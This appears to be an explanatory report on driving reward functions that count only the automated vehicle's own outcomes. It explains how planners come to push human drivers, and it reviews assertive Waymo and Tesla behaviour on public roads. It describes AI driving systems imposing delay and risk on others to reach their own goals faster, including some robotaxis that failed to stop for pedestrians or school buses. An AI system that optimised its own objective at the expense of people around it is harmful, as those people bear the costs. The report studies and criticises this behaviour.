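# Self-interested and socially aware rewards for automated driving, and their effects on other road users

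## What does a driving reward count, and whom does it leave out?

In an automated vehicle, software makes the driving decisions. Several times a second it chooses whether to hold speed, brake, change lanes or edge forward at a junction. In much of the research on automated driving, the software ranks these options using a reward function, a rule that scores each step of driving. The rule adds points for outcomes the designers want, such as distance covered towards the destination, and subtracts points for outcomes they want to avoid, such as a crash. Engineers in planning and control tend to write the same rule with the sign reversed, call it a cost function and minimise it.

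A manoeuvre that increases an automated vehicle's reward can slow, startle or endanger other road users. An ego-centric reward counts only outcomes for the automated vehicle (the "ego vehicle" in the technical literature) and its occupants, while a socially aware reward also counts outcomes for other road users. How much this distinction matters in practice depends on what designers include in the reward, and most published rewards are sums of a few terms.

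### From a score to a manoeuvre

A policy is a mapping from what the vehicle observes to what it does. The planner is the software that chooses the vehicle's next manoeuvre or path, whether by searching through candidates, by solving an optimisation problem or by running a learned policy. In reinforcement learning, designers let the software drive in a simulator, score every step, and adjust the policy so that the total rises. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write that total, the return of a drive τ, as

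$$G(\tau)=R(s_1,a_1,s_2)+R(s_2,a_2,s_3)+\dots+R(s_{T-1},a_{T-1},s_T)$$

where R is the reward function, s_1, s_2 and so on are the successive states of the road, a_1, a_2 and so on are the vehicle's actions, and T marks the end of the drive. A policy's score is the return it can expect on average. Training compares policies on that number alone, so an outcome that does not enter R has no influence of its own on which policy wins.

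What goes into R varies less than one might expect. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms they found into four groups and gave the general form as a weighted sum:

$$r = w_{safety}\,r_{safety} + w_{progress}\,r_{progress} + w_{comfort}\,r_{comfort} + w_{rules}\,r_{rules}$$

The safety term usually subtracts a fixed amount for a collision. The progress term rewards distance covered, speed, or arrival. Comfort terms penalise hard acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and rule terms cover things such as speed limits and keeping to the lane. Most of the publications in that review add the terms without weighting them.

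For example, in a reward that Min, Kim and Huh published in 2019, and that Knox and colleagues write out in full, the vehicle drives at between 40 and 80 km/h and earns up to 1 point a step for speed. It gains 0.5 points for overtaking another vehicle, and loses 0.25 for changing lane and 10 for a collision. Changing lane once and then overtaking one vehicle therefore earns a net 0.25 points, plus any points for higher speed. The total is the same whether the next lane was empty or a driver in it had to brake.

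### What a collision penalty covers

An ego-centric reward still gives other people some protection, because a collision penalty discourages crashes that would harm them as well as the occupants. The size of the penalty can also vary with the kind of collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) deducts 10 points for a collision with another vehicle and 15 for one with a pedestrian or cyclist. Other rewards increase the penalty with the square of the vehicle's speed at impact. Some also penalize a short time to collision, which is the time left until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed, and this discourages tailgating too.

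Suppose the automated vehicle pulls into a short gap and the driver behind brakes hard enough to avoid it. The collision term stays at zero because she braked, but the reward does not count the time she loses or the fright she may get. She is also at more risk, since the car behind her may not stop in time. If the two human drivers collide, a penalty for the automated vehicle's own collisions does not cover the crash.

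NAVSIM, a benchmark on which research groups compare planners, has an unusually explicit version of this boundary. Its score, as *PlanWAM* (2026) sets it out, is

$$PDMS = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC stands for "no at-fault collision" and DAC for staying on the drivable area. Either can reduce the whole score to zero. The weighted part covers time to collision, the ego vehicle's progress and its comfort. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), the vehicle is at fault if it hits something with its front, strikes a stopped object, or makes side contact while straddling lanes or after leaving the drivable area, but these cases do not include being struck from behind.

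The omission has a sensible reason. *MORE* (2026) explains that in the benchmark's first version, the surrounding traffic follows recorded paths and does not react, so a recorded car would run into the back of any automated vehicle that drove a little more slowly than the original driver. But this also means that nobody in the test can brake for the automated vehicle or be delayed by it. NAVSIM's score is a test result, not necessarily a training reward, but a planner can do well on it without its developers learning anything about the delay it would cause.

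### Externalities, baselines and a merge

Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on someone who had no part in the decision. The driver who has to brake bears such a cost. An externality can also be a benefit, as when a vehicle hangs back and lets a bus leave its stop sooner.

Measuring an externality requires a baseline, which is what would have happened otherwise. The burden is the delay, braking, discomfort or risk that a vehicle causes other road users compared with that baseline. The baseline might be that the vehicle waited, or that it was not on the road at all, and these baselines can give different figures for the same manoeuvre. Courtesy terms, which penalise a vehicle for the inconvenience it causes, therefore have to use one or the other.

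A vehicle at the end of a slip road can merge now, legally and without a collision, or let two cars pass first. Waiting is the baseline for comparison.

| Effect of merging now, compared with waiting | Seconds gained or lost |
|---|---|
| Automated vehicle | +4 |
| Driver behind | −3 |
| Next driver | −2 |
| Total that an ego-centric reward counts | +4 |
| Total if all three count equally | −1 |

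With an ego-centric reward, merging gains 4 seconds, so the planner merges. If the reward adds up everyone's seconds at equal weight, merging loses 1 second overall, so the planner waits. The road, the cars and the forecast of each driver's behavior are the same in both cases. Raising the collision penalty would not change the ego-centric choice, because merging causes no collision here.

Time is easy to add up in seconds, but fright and risk are harder to put on the same scale. Knox and colleagues suggest solving this by pricing every outcome in money.

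### The stakeholder list and the missing-attribute check

Knox and colleagues also list what a driving reward might have to include: progress, journey time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and impacts on the world outside the vehicle. Those outside impacts fall on people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists and the public body that builds and maintains the road, and they extend to pollution and the climate. The stakeholders include passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, nearby residents and society at large. They argue that the weight due to each stakeholder will differ between manufacturers and between regions with different driving cultures, so a single reward may not suit every place.

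They then examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail and largely through correspondence with the researchers. The rewards date from 2017 to 2020. For nine of the ten, the team could compare the estimated return of a drive that ends in a crash halfway with that of a car that never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return, though one was for a racing game. Under the strictest of the nine, a policy would still have been acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as the team's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even other people's interest in not being hit, which these rewards mostly counted, carried very little weight.

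One of the eight sanity checks in the paper by Knox and colleagues looks for outcomes that a reward leaves out. They take the point from Amodei and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 that an omission "implicitly expresses indifference" to what is omitted. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward with a term for progress and none for the passenger's experience, under which the vehicle may learn to accelerate and brake violently. The same reasoning applies to the driver behind. None of the ten rewards they reproduce has a term for another driver's lost time or forced braking. The closest terms are penalties for driving on the pavement or in the oncoming lane, a bonus for keeping away from other vehicles, and small penalties for changing lane.

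Knox and colleagues treat a failure on this check as a warning rather than proof of a flaw, which seems right, because an omitted outcome may be rare or another term may happen to track it. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, will prevent some cutting in. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) rewards each vehicle for its own speed, subtracts a penalty for every lane change, and presents this design as taking some account of the effect on surrounding traffic. But the penalty is the same on an empty road as it is a few metres in front of a lorry. Knox and colleagues make a related objection, that lane-change penalties also discourage a vehicle from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. They generally advise measuring the outcome itself, which here would mean the other driver's braking or delay.

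The way designers choose rewards makes such gaps hard to notice. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error until the vehicle drove acceptably. This tuning corrects the faults that designers look for, but they can miss a three-second delay to another simulated driver because it does not lower the ego vehicle's success rate.

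### Rewards since 2024

Later reviews describe rewards with much the same contents. Abouelazm and colleagues found that the usual industry standard for comfort concerns vibration in the passenger's spine, and that several rewards include a bonus for overtaking. They criticise the field for crude weighting, ignoring context and neglecting fuel and cost, but their general criticisms don't mention delay to others. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists collisions, speed and distance from the lane centre among the most frequent terms. The rarer terms it lists include a penalty when a pedestrian comes within a safety buffer, so a near miss can count, but it lists no term for making someone else brake or wait. Its "brake cost" and the average speed it includes among common test measures both refer to the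 ego vehicle.

*Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) studies how automated and human-driven vehicles flow together, but it states the passenger's safety and comfort as its primary objective. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), the reward changes depending on whether the passenger asks for a fast or a comfortable ride, and only traffic rules and collision avoidance protect other road users. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) separates reward terms that concern a single vehicle from those that concern two vehicles together. The individual terms include a target speed of 15 m/s and ride comfort, while the joint terms cover only collision avoidance.

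Some recent rewards also count effects on other road users. *How to Brake?* (2025) trains emergency braking with a penalty for the risk of colliding with the vehicle behind as well as the one ahead. *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026), designed for connected vehicles that cooperate at a junction, adds a shared term for queues and for how quickly the junction clears. A traffic-control example in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the average speed of all vehicles present, including those the software does not control, and by design has no separate term for safety. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) weighs other drivers' outcomes against a driver's own, but its purpose is to generate varied traffic scenarios. These examples all come from published research in specialised settings, so they do not show what commercial vehicles optimise.

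In self-play, a popular recent approach, copies of one policy drive among each other in simulation. *Pictura* (2026) and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) both adapt the reward of Gigaflow, a self-play system from 2025. *Pictura* sums eleven terms, including terms for goals, collisions, comfort, lane position and speeding, but none for delay to others.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies on a map of Tartu with a Gigaflow-style reward. The vehicle earns 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint and up to 0.00025 for every tenth of a second it moves along the road at 2.5 m/s or more. Standing still for ten seconds therefore loses it up to 0.025 points, a tenth of the reward for a waypoint, and the reward gives no points for letting a pedestrian cross.

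The researchers placed a pedestrian at the kerb of a crosswalk in 64 scenarios, and the vehicle stopped in 39% of them. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the vehicle stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and cut across in front in 15%. The researchers count passing behind as yielding, which is fair in terms of collisions. It is less clear whether a real pedestrian would feel that the car had yielded. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths, so they could not react to the car.

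Results were similar when two vehicles met at a junction or roundabout. In 63 scenarios, each with one vehicle on the main road and one behind a give-way line, there were no collisions, but in 59% of them the vehicle on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one scenario. The vehicles had learned to avoid each other but not who had right of way. Sisask and colleagues list relying too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation as one likely reason for their policies' poor benchmark results. They propose a penalty for driving past pedestrians who are waiting to cross, but they have no similar remedy for give-way lines yet because they have not found a general way to compute whether a vehicle yielded.

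## How does a planner that counts only itself come to push human drivers?

A planner whose reward leaves out other drivers will push them only if it can also predict, or learn by trial and error, that they will brake or move aside if it goes first. Many planners can do neither.

### Other cars as moving obstacles

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes the traditional approach, in which the software forecasts where each nearby car will go, then plans to stay out of the way. Suppose a loaded, software-driven van that accelerates slowly could enter a lane at 15 m/s, ten metres ahead of a driver doing 20 m/s. If the software forecasts that she will stay at 20 m/s, it predicts that she will hit the van in under three seconds. The collision penalty then rules out the manoeuvre, however much time the van would save.

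Such a planner can still be a nuisance. It may enter a gap that is just long enough according to the forecast but feels short to the driver behind, who may then brake. But the forecast assumed she would keep the same speed, so the planner gained nothing by expecting her to brake. It therefore has no reason to prefer manoeuvres that make people brake, and in that sense it cannot exploit anyone. The drawback is what Sadigh and colleagues call defensive and opaque driving, and on a busy road the van may wait a long time.

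### Planning around the driver's reply

Sadigh and colleagues gave the planner a forecast that changes with the car's own plan. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, her doctoral thesis, sets out the method as two optimisations, one inside the other:

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0,\,u_R,\,u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\big)$$

$$u_H^*(x_0,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0,\,u_R,\,u_H)$$

Here x_0 is the current state of the road, u_R is a sequence of steering and acceleration commands that the car might carry out over the next few moments, and u_H is the human driver's sequence. R_R and R_H are the car's and the driver's total rewards over those moments. For each plan the car might choose, the second line gives the response that would earn the human the most reward. The first line gives the plan that earns the car the most reward, given the human's predicted response. The car carries out only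 the first step of that plan, observes the result and solves the whole problem again.

In the van example, the driver would rather brake than crash, so the second line predicts that she brakes. The forecast then contains no collision, so the van pulls out.

In a full game, each side would also reason about how to influence the other. Sadigh argues that this is computationally infeasible when steering and speed vary continuously, and that people do not solve games in everyday tasks, so she uses a leader-follower model (a Stackelberg game), in which one side commits to an action and the other responds to it. The car leads, and the driver takes its plan as given.

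Sadigh accepts that the model would not work well with an adversarial driver. The model also assumes that an ordinary driver has a good deal of foresight, because she responds to the car's whole plan, including the part it has not yet carried out. Sadigh justifies this on the grounds that people can extrapolate what a car is about to do over a short horizon. But if the driver behind the van needs half a second longer than the model assumes, she uses up about 2.5 of her ten metres before she brakes.

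The source of the pushing is visible in the gradient, which tells the optimiser how the car's reward changes when it alters its plan slightly:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

The first term is the direct effect of the change, such as a higher speed. The second is what the car gains because the driver responds. A planner that treats other cars as moving obstacles sets the second term to zero, while Sadigh's planner computes it. At the driver's best reply, a small change in her own driving no longer improves her reward, so the derivative of R_H with respect to u_H is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

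$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

A human driver's response is large when the car's move changes her best action and she gives up little by adapting. A driver who puts a high weight on keeping her distance, relative to keeping her speed, will tend to respond more, which makes her more useful to a planner trying to move into the gap in front of her.

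### Where the driver's reward comes from

To predict a reply, the planner needs R_H. Sadigh estimated it with inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from someone's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. She wrote the driver's reward as a weighted sum of hand-chosen features: distance from the edges of the road, position in the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and distance from the other vehicle. The method assumes that a driver is more likely to choose actions with a higher reward:

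$$P(u_H\mid x_0,w)=\frac{\exp R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H)}{\int \exp R_H(x_0,u_R,\tilde u_H)\,d\tilde u_H}$$

It then looks for the weights w that make the recorded driving most probable.

The demonstrations came from a single driver in a simulator, among automated cars that followed routes fixed in advance. Those cars could not give way, so the recordings contain only the human adapting to the cars. This suits the leader-follower model, but it is a narrow basis for predicting how another driver will respond when a car edges into their lane.

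### What the simulator study tested

Sadigh compared two rewards. Under the control reward, the car avoided collisions and kept up its speed. The experimental reward added a term for a particular effect on the human driver, such as a penalty on the square of her speed. Ten people with at least two years' driving experience then drove against both versions in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals.

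| Effect added to the car's reward | What the car did | Result with the ten drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes slower | Merged in front of her | Lower squared speed than in the control condition: F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver moves left, or right | Blocked two lanes | Shift in the intended direction both times: F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver crosses a junction first | Backed up slightly | More drivers went first: χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

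These statistics are strong evidence that the effects were not due to chance, but they do not measure how many seconds or km/h anyone lost. They also rest on many measurements of the same ten people. Sadigh plotted the real drivers beside a simulated driver who followed the model exactly. The real drivers moved in the intended direction but did not match the simulated one.

The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about ego-centric rewards. The car slowed people down because the researchers had rewarded it for doing so. A reward that counts only the car's own progress has no such term, so the study doesn't show whether the car would still cut in.

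In simulation, Sadigh also gave the car the simple task of reaching its destination quickly, and the 2016 paper reports that the car merges in front of a human "to reach its own goal faster". A poster by Sadigh and colleagues compares two planners. The one that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind her, while the one that models her reaction predicts that she will brake and merges ahead. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the work, reports that the planner that predicts reactions is also more efficient. A goal and a sufficiently accurate model of a driver who prefers braking to crashing were enough to make the car push in front of people, without anyone programming it to be aggressive.

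### Influence that helps and influence that costs

Not every such effect is a burden. The planner already has a rough way to tell the difference, because it has to calculate the driver's reward in order to predict her. One could compare that reward with its value under a baseline:

$$\Delta R_H = R_H(\text{with the manoeuvre})-R_H(\text{with the baseline})$$

If the difference is negative, the driver is worse off by her estimated reward, R_H, even though braking was her best available response. The planner uses R_H to predict what she will do but leaves it out when choosing its own actions. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) proposes making courtesy part of the planning. Influencing drivers can also serve a wider aim, as in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018).

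On this test, cutting in to slow a driver leaves her worse off. Backing up at a junction so that she can go first probably benefits her, although it may confuse her. A third example from Sadigh's thesis shows that a car can help another driver even when its reward contains no incentive to do so. The car was trying to find out whether a simulated driver beside it wanted to merge into its lane. It slowed and moved over slightly to see how she would react, which made room for her, and she completed the merge sooner. The move that gave the car information also happened to give her a gap, but with a different layout of traffic it might not have.

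The manoeuvre in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) is harder to classify. The paper presents it as a service to the driver. A simulated human follows an automated vehicle in the outer lane of a two-lane motorway. Both are travelling at 20 m/s, but the human would prefer 25 m/s. The automated vehicle alternates five seconds of observing with five seconds of probing, in which it varies its driving to see how she reacts. After 50 seconds it estimates her preferred speed at 23.56 m/s. A version that only observes estimates 19.86 m/s, because a driver stuck behind a slow car looks like a driver who wants to go slowly. If the estimate is above a cutoff, set at 23 m/s in this example, the vehicle waits until a wide gap in the inner lane is near and then brakes to block her. She changes lane and can speed up.

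After a short delay, the human driver is better off than if she had stayed behind at 20 m/s, but worse off than if the lane had been empty, because the automated vehicle was what held her up. It could also have moved over itself. Whether the same few seconds of braking count as help or as an imposition therefore depends on the baseline. In the second scenario, the vehicle merges first and then slows to open a gap for the human, which is easier to describe as help.

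### Predictions learned from recordings

A planner can come to push people without any model of what they want. Many prediction systems learn from recorded traffic, and some also take the car's own plan as an input. This is called plan-conditioned prediction, and it can be used to predict what the car behind will do if this car merges now. Recorded traffic supports a slightly different prediction, although this seems like the right one to make.

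Human drivers tend to merge into a short gap when the driver behind has already left room, slowed down or flashed their lights. In recordings of human driving, merging and yielding therefore occur together partly because the yielding came first. A model trained on these recordings can wrongly predict that merging will make the driver behind yield.

Suppose a dataset holds 100 encounters at a short gap. In 50 of them the driver behind is willing to yield, and in the other 50 she is not. The merging drivers can usually tell which is which, so they go ahead in 40 of the first group and only 5 of the second. Of the 45 merges on record, 40 met a willing driver:

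$$P(\text{yield}\mid\text{merge})=\frac{40}{45}\approx 89\%$$

Now an automated vehicle merges at every such gap because its planner has settled on that plan. If the merge itself changes nobody's mind, only half of the drivers yield:

$$P(\text{yield}\mid do(\text{merge}))=\frac{50}{100}=50\%$$

The *do* notation, which comes from the study of cause and effect, marks an action that someone imposes from outside rather than one that an observer happens to see. A planner that uses the first figure overestimates how often others will give way, and it will select the manoeuvres with the largest overestimates because those appear most rewarding. The rate at which real drivers give way would fall somewhere between the two figures, because some would brake for a car that had already started to move over.

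Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka named the problem in the title of a 2022 paper, "Interventional behavior prediction: Avoiding overly confident anticipation in interactive prediction". *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2023), which cites their paper, applies conditional prediction to robots that work with people.

More recordings of drivers choosing when to merge would only make the estimate of 89% more precise. To bring the estimate closer to 50%, the model needs either data on the cues those drivers relied on or examples of merges made without regard to those cues. Collecting those examples on a public road would mean imposing on other drivers.

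### Simulated drivers who always brake

Reinforcement learning can reach the same behaviour with no explicit prediction at all. What the policy learns about people depends on how the simulated people drive. In many simulators they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that gives a driver's acceleration from speed, gap and closing speed. Wang and colleagues used it to generate the human driving in their experiments. In its usual form it is

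$$a = a_{max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_{des}}\right)^4-\left(\frac{d_{des}}{d}\right)^2\right]$$

where v is the driver's speed, v_des is the speed she would like, d is the gap to the vehicle ahead and d_des is the gap she would like. With their settings, a driver at 20 m/s wants a gap of 32 metres behind a vehicle travelling at the same speed. If a car pulls in 20 metres ahead of her, the formula has her brake gently, at about 1.4 m/s². At ten metres the figure is about 7 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

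The simulated driver applies that braking at once, because the formula doesn't include reaction time, distraction or refusal to yield. Early in training, a policy occasionally cuts in by accident. Each time, the driver behind brakes and prevents a collision, so the policy receives its reward for speed without a collision penalty. Training reinforces the actions that preceded the reward, so the policy learns to cut into short gaps in front of human drivers.

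Replacing the formula with a learned driver may not remove the problem. In self-play, the other drivers also learn to avoid collisions, and Sisask and colleagues suspected that their Tartu policies had come to rely on this cooperation. Researchers could test this directly by training the same policy twice, once among drivers who always brake and once among drivers who sometimes do not, and counting how often each version cuts in.

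### When the driver does not yield

All three routes depend on a forecast, explicit or learned, that human drivers will yield, and the forecast will sometimes be wrong. Sadigh acknowledges that her own model has this problem, because some drivers would not brake for a merging car, and the same driver may behave differently when distracted by a phone. The first version of the planner also considered only the most probable reaction, so it would treat a driver who gives way six times in ten as one who always gives way.

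One remedy is to plan with the full range of reactions. Take the merge from the previous section, which saves the automated vehicle 4 seconds, and price a collision at 1,000 seconds. If a collision follows whenever the driver fails to yield, and p is the probability that she yields, merging pays only when

$$4p > 1000\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when } p > 99.6\%$$

An ego-centric planner with well-calibrated forecasts would therefore avoid pushing most drivers when it is unsure whether they will give way. The collision penalty discourages it from taking that risk, which protects the other driver as well as the car's occupants. But the planner would still push drivers who are almost certain to give way, and a better forecast would let it identify more of them.

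Sadigh's later experiments show what this selection can look like. She added a reward for information, so that the car would act in ways that revealed whether a driver was paying attention:

$$r = \lambda\big(H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})\big)+r_R$$

Here b_t is the car's current estimate of the driver's state, H measures the uncertainty of that estimate, and λ sets how heavily the car weighs reducing that uncertainty against its ordinary reward r_R. To gain information, the car nudged into the driver's lane, braked in front of her or inched into a junction. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove against it in the simulator, sometimes concentrating and sometimes playing a game on a phone. On average, the software estimated a 66% probability that drivers were attentive when they were concentrating and 34% when they were on the phone. Probing distinguished attentive from distracted drivers better than passive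 observation did.

The car completed the merge only if the human driver was paying attention. When the driver was distracted, the car moved back into its own lane, and at the junction it stopped or even reversed. This is sensible for safety, but it means that only attentive drivers give up their place in the lane.

Probing also has the drawback that the car must disturb people to find out how they react. It was not always safe either. Sadigh reports that in a simulator, the car's ordinary reward, which traded safety against reaching a goal, sometimes brought it dangerously close to the human's vehicle and even led to collisions. On a road there would also be a car behind the driver who brakes. Sadigh's planner models only one human at a time, so it cannot predict how that braking would affect the next driver.

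### When a good human driver would push too

One possible defence of this behaviour is that people drive the same way. Sadigh opens her chapter on probing with a human who edges towards the next lane to see whether another driver will make room. In *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a review of research on how drivers negotiate, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that in congested traffic the law forbids collisions but does not specify how drivers should compete or cooperate for gaps, so drivers rely on informal norms. The review adds that a car which hesitates between going and yielding can confuse other drivers and cause accidents or jams. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of the work by Sadigh's group, goes further and describes actions that influence human drivers as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings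 safer.

The defence justifies letting an automated vehicle sometimes make others brake, because a car that waited at the end of a slip road until nobody had to adjust their speed would hold up everyone behind it. The defence is less convincing as a case for the ego-centric reward, because a good driver who pushes also considers what is at stake for other people. She may edge in when the queue behind her is long and hang back when the road is about to clear.

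In the previous section's merge, going first saved the automated vehicle 4 seconds and delayed two other drivers by a combined 5 seconds. A planner that counts everyone equally would wait, because the total is a loss of 1 second. If three cars were queued behind the automated vehicle on the slip road, and each also got away 4 seconds sooner when it went first, the total would be 4 + 12 − 5 = +11 seconds, and the same planner would merge, firmly if necessary. The ego-centric planner merges in both cases because it counts only its own 4 seconds.

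## Do automated cars on public roads impose on other people?

Some automated cars have imposed on other people by pulling out or moving off in a way that startled or annoyed those nearby, and others by stopping and blocking the road. The evidence comes from company statements, news reports, complaints and crash records. It is much less clear how often either happens compared with human driving. The companies do not publish their reward functions, so outsiders cannot check whether the cars merge for the same reason as the ego-centric planner above.

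### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. For years its cars had a reputation for excessive caution, but that changed in 2025. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025).

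Ludwick gave two reasons for the change. Waymo needed it to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. That disruption affects other road users as well as Waymo's customers. One regular passenger told Bindley that her Waymo had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, and anyone behind the Waymo would have had to wait too. Ludwick gave the example of a stopped delivery truck. The law forbids crossing a double yellow line but also forbids obstructing traffic, so Waymo's cars now cross the line to get round the truck, as a human driver would.

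David Margines, another product director at Waymo, told the San Francisco Chronicle that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what people expect of other drivers. He also said that the company's data showed the cars had become safer. The local news site SFist, which relayed his comments, noted that it had not seen those data.

### What people saw at junctions, crosswalks and in lanes

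The mildest change is at four-way stops, where drivers who arrive together have to settle who goes first. In WUKY's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, Bindley said that a Waymo used to let the other driver go first every time, but is now more likely to take its turn if it arrives first. When it does, the other driver waits a few seconds longer than she would have with the old Waymo, but no longer than she would with a car that follows the order of arrival.

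Other observations are harder to excuse. A man walking to his gym told Bindley that a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it, while he was still in the crosswalk. It did not hit or delay him, but it took him "off guard". The Chronicle also described Waymos starting to roll when a pedestrian has nearly crossed the road, and SFist pointed out that many human drivers do this, although it is technically illegal.

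The lane-change reports come from a few witnesses. In September 2025, a driver in a two-lane San Francisco tunnel saw two Waymos ahead of her change lanes at the same time, which she had never seen anyone do there. Bindley also describes a Waymo that set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno, south of the city, stopped a Waymo after watching it make an illegal U-turn. Waymo said its cars are designed to follow the rules of the road, and Ludwick would not discuss individual incidents. None of these accounts mentions another driver having to brake, so they are better evidence that the cars' driving style has changed than that the change imposes on other people.

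Some problems at crosswalks began before 2025. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarised a Washington Post columnist's experiment on his own San Francisco street. He recorded more than a dozen times when a Waymo drove past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk. The cars apparently gave way less reliably to him than to other drivers.

### What changed in 2026

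The assertive style continued into 2026. A Los Angeles Times columnist was riding in a Waymo in Venice Beach at rush hour when it nudged its way into bumper-to-bumper traffic to turn left, evidently annoying the drivers around it. She called it "a real jerk move", though many human drivers do the same on that sort of street.

Regulators focused on more specific failures. Austin's largest school district had reported at least 19 incidents in which Waymos did not fully stop for school buses loading or unloading children, which is illegal in every American state. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* links these violations to the more assertive driving. The link is plausible, but it is the journalist's interpretation, and a car that failed to recognise a bus's stop signal would behave the same way. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025. In November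 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it was installed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

That month California also barred Waymo from the state's freeways, after its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. In one of the incidents behind the ban, a Waymo tried to pass a police car that was weaving across all the lanes to slow traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, thinks the software could not interpret an unfamiliar situation, although it would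 have looked like impatience to anyone watching.

### Tesla lets the driver choose

Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver watches and stays ready to take over. The driver can choose among five speed profiles, which Tesla's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes as follows:

| Profile | Behaviour, according to Tesla |
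|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and changes lane as little as possible |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lane more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry and changes lane more often still |

Tesla first tried a Mad Max setting in 2018 and withdrew it after a public outcry, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*. Tesla brought it back in a software update in autumn 2025. According to the release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed. Drivers had used the scroll wheel to set how far the car could depart from the speed limit, but after the update the wheel selected a profile instead. A driver who uses the wheel to go faster therefore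 also gets more lane changes.

Choosing a profile resembles choosing how much weight to put on progress, though the manual doesn't explain how the profiles work inside the software. The person who chooses saves the time, while the drivers behind have no say, even though each extra lane change may put the car in front of one of them. Like Mad Max, Sloth can also burden other drivers, because on a single-lane road it holds up everyone behind who would have driven at the limit.

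In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max driver assistance mode after drivers reported on social media that cars using it could exceed the speed limit. The agency added that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). NHTSA had already opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving on 7 October, covering about 2.88 million vehicles (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

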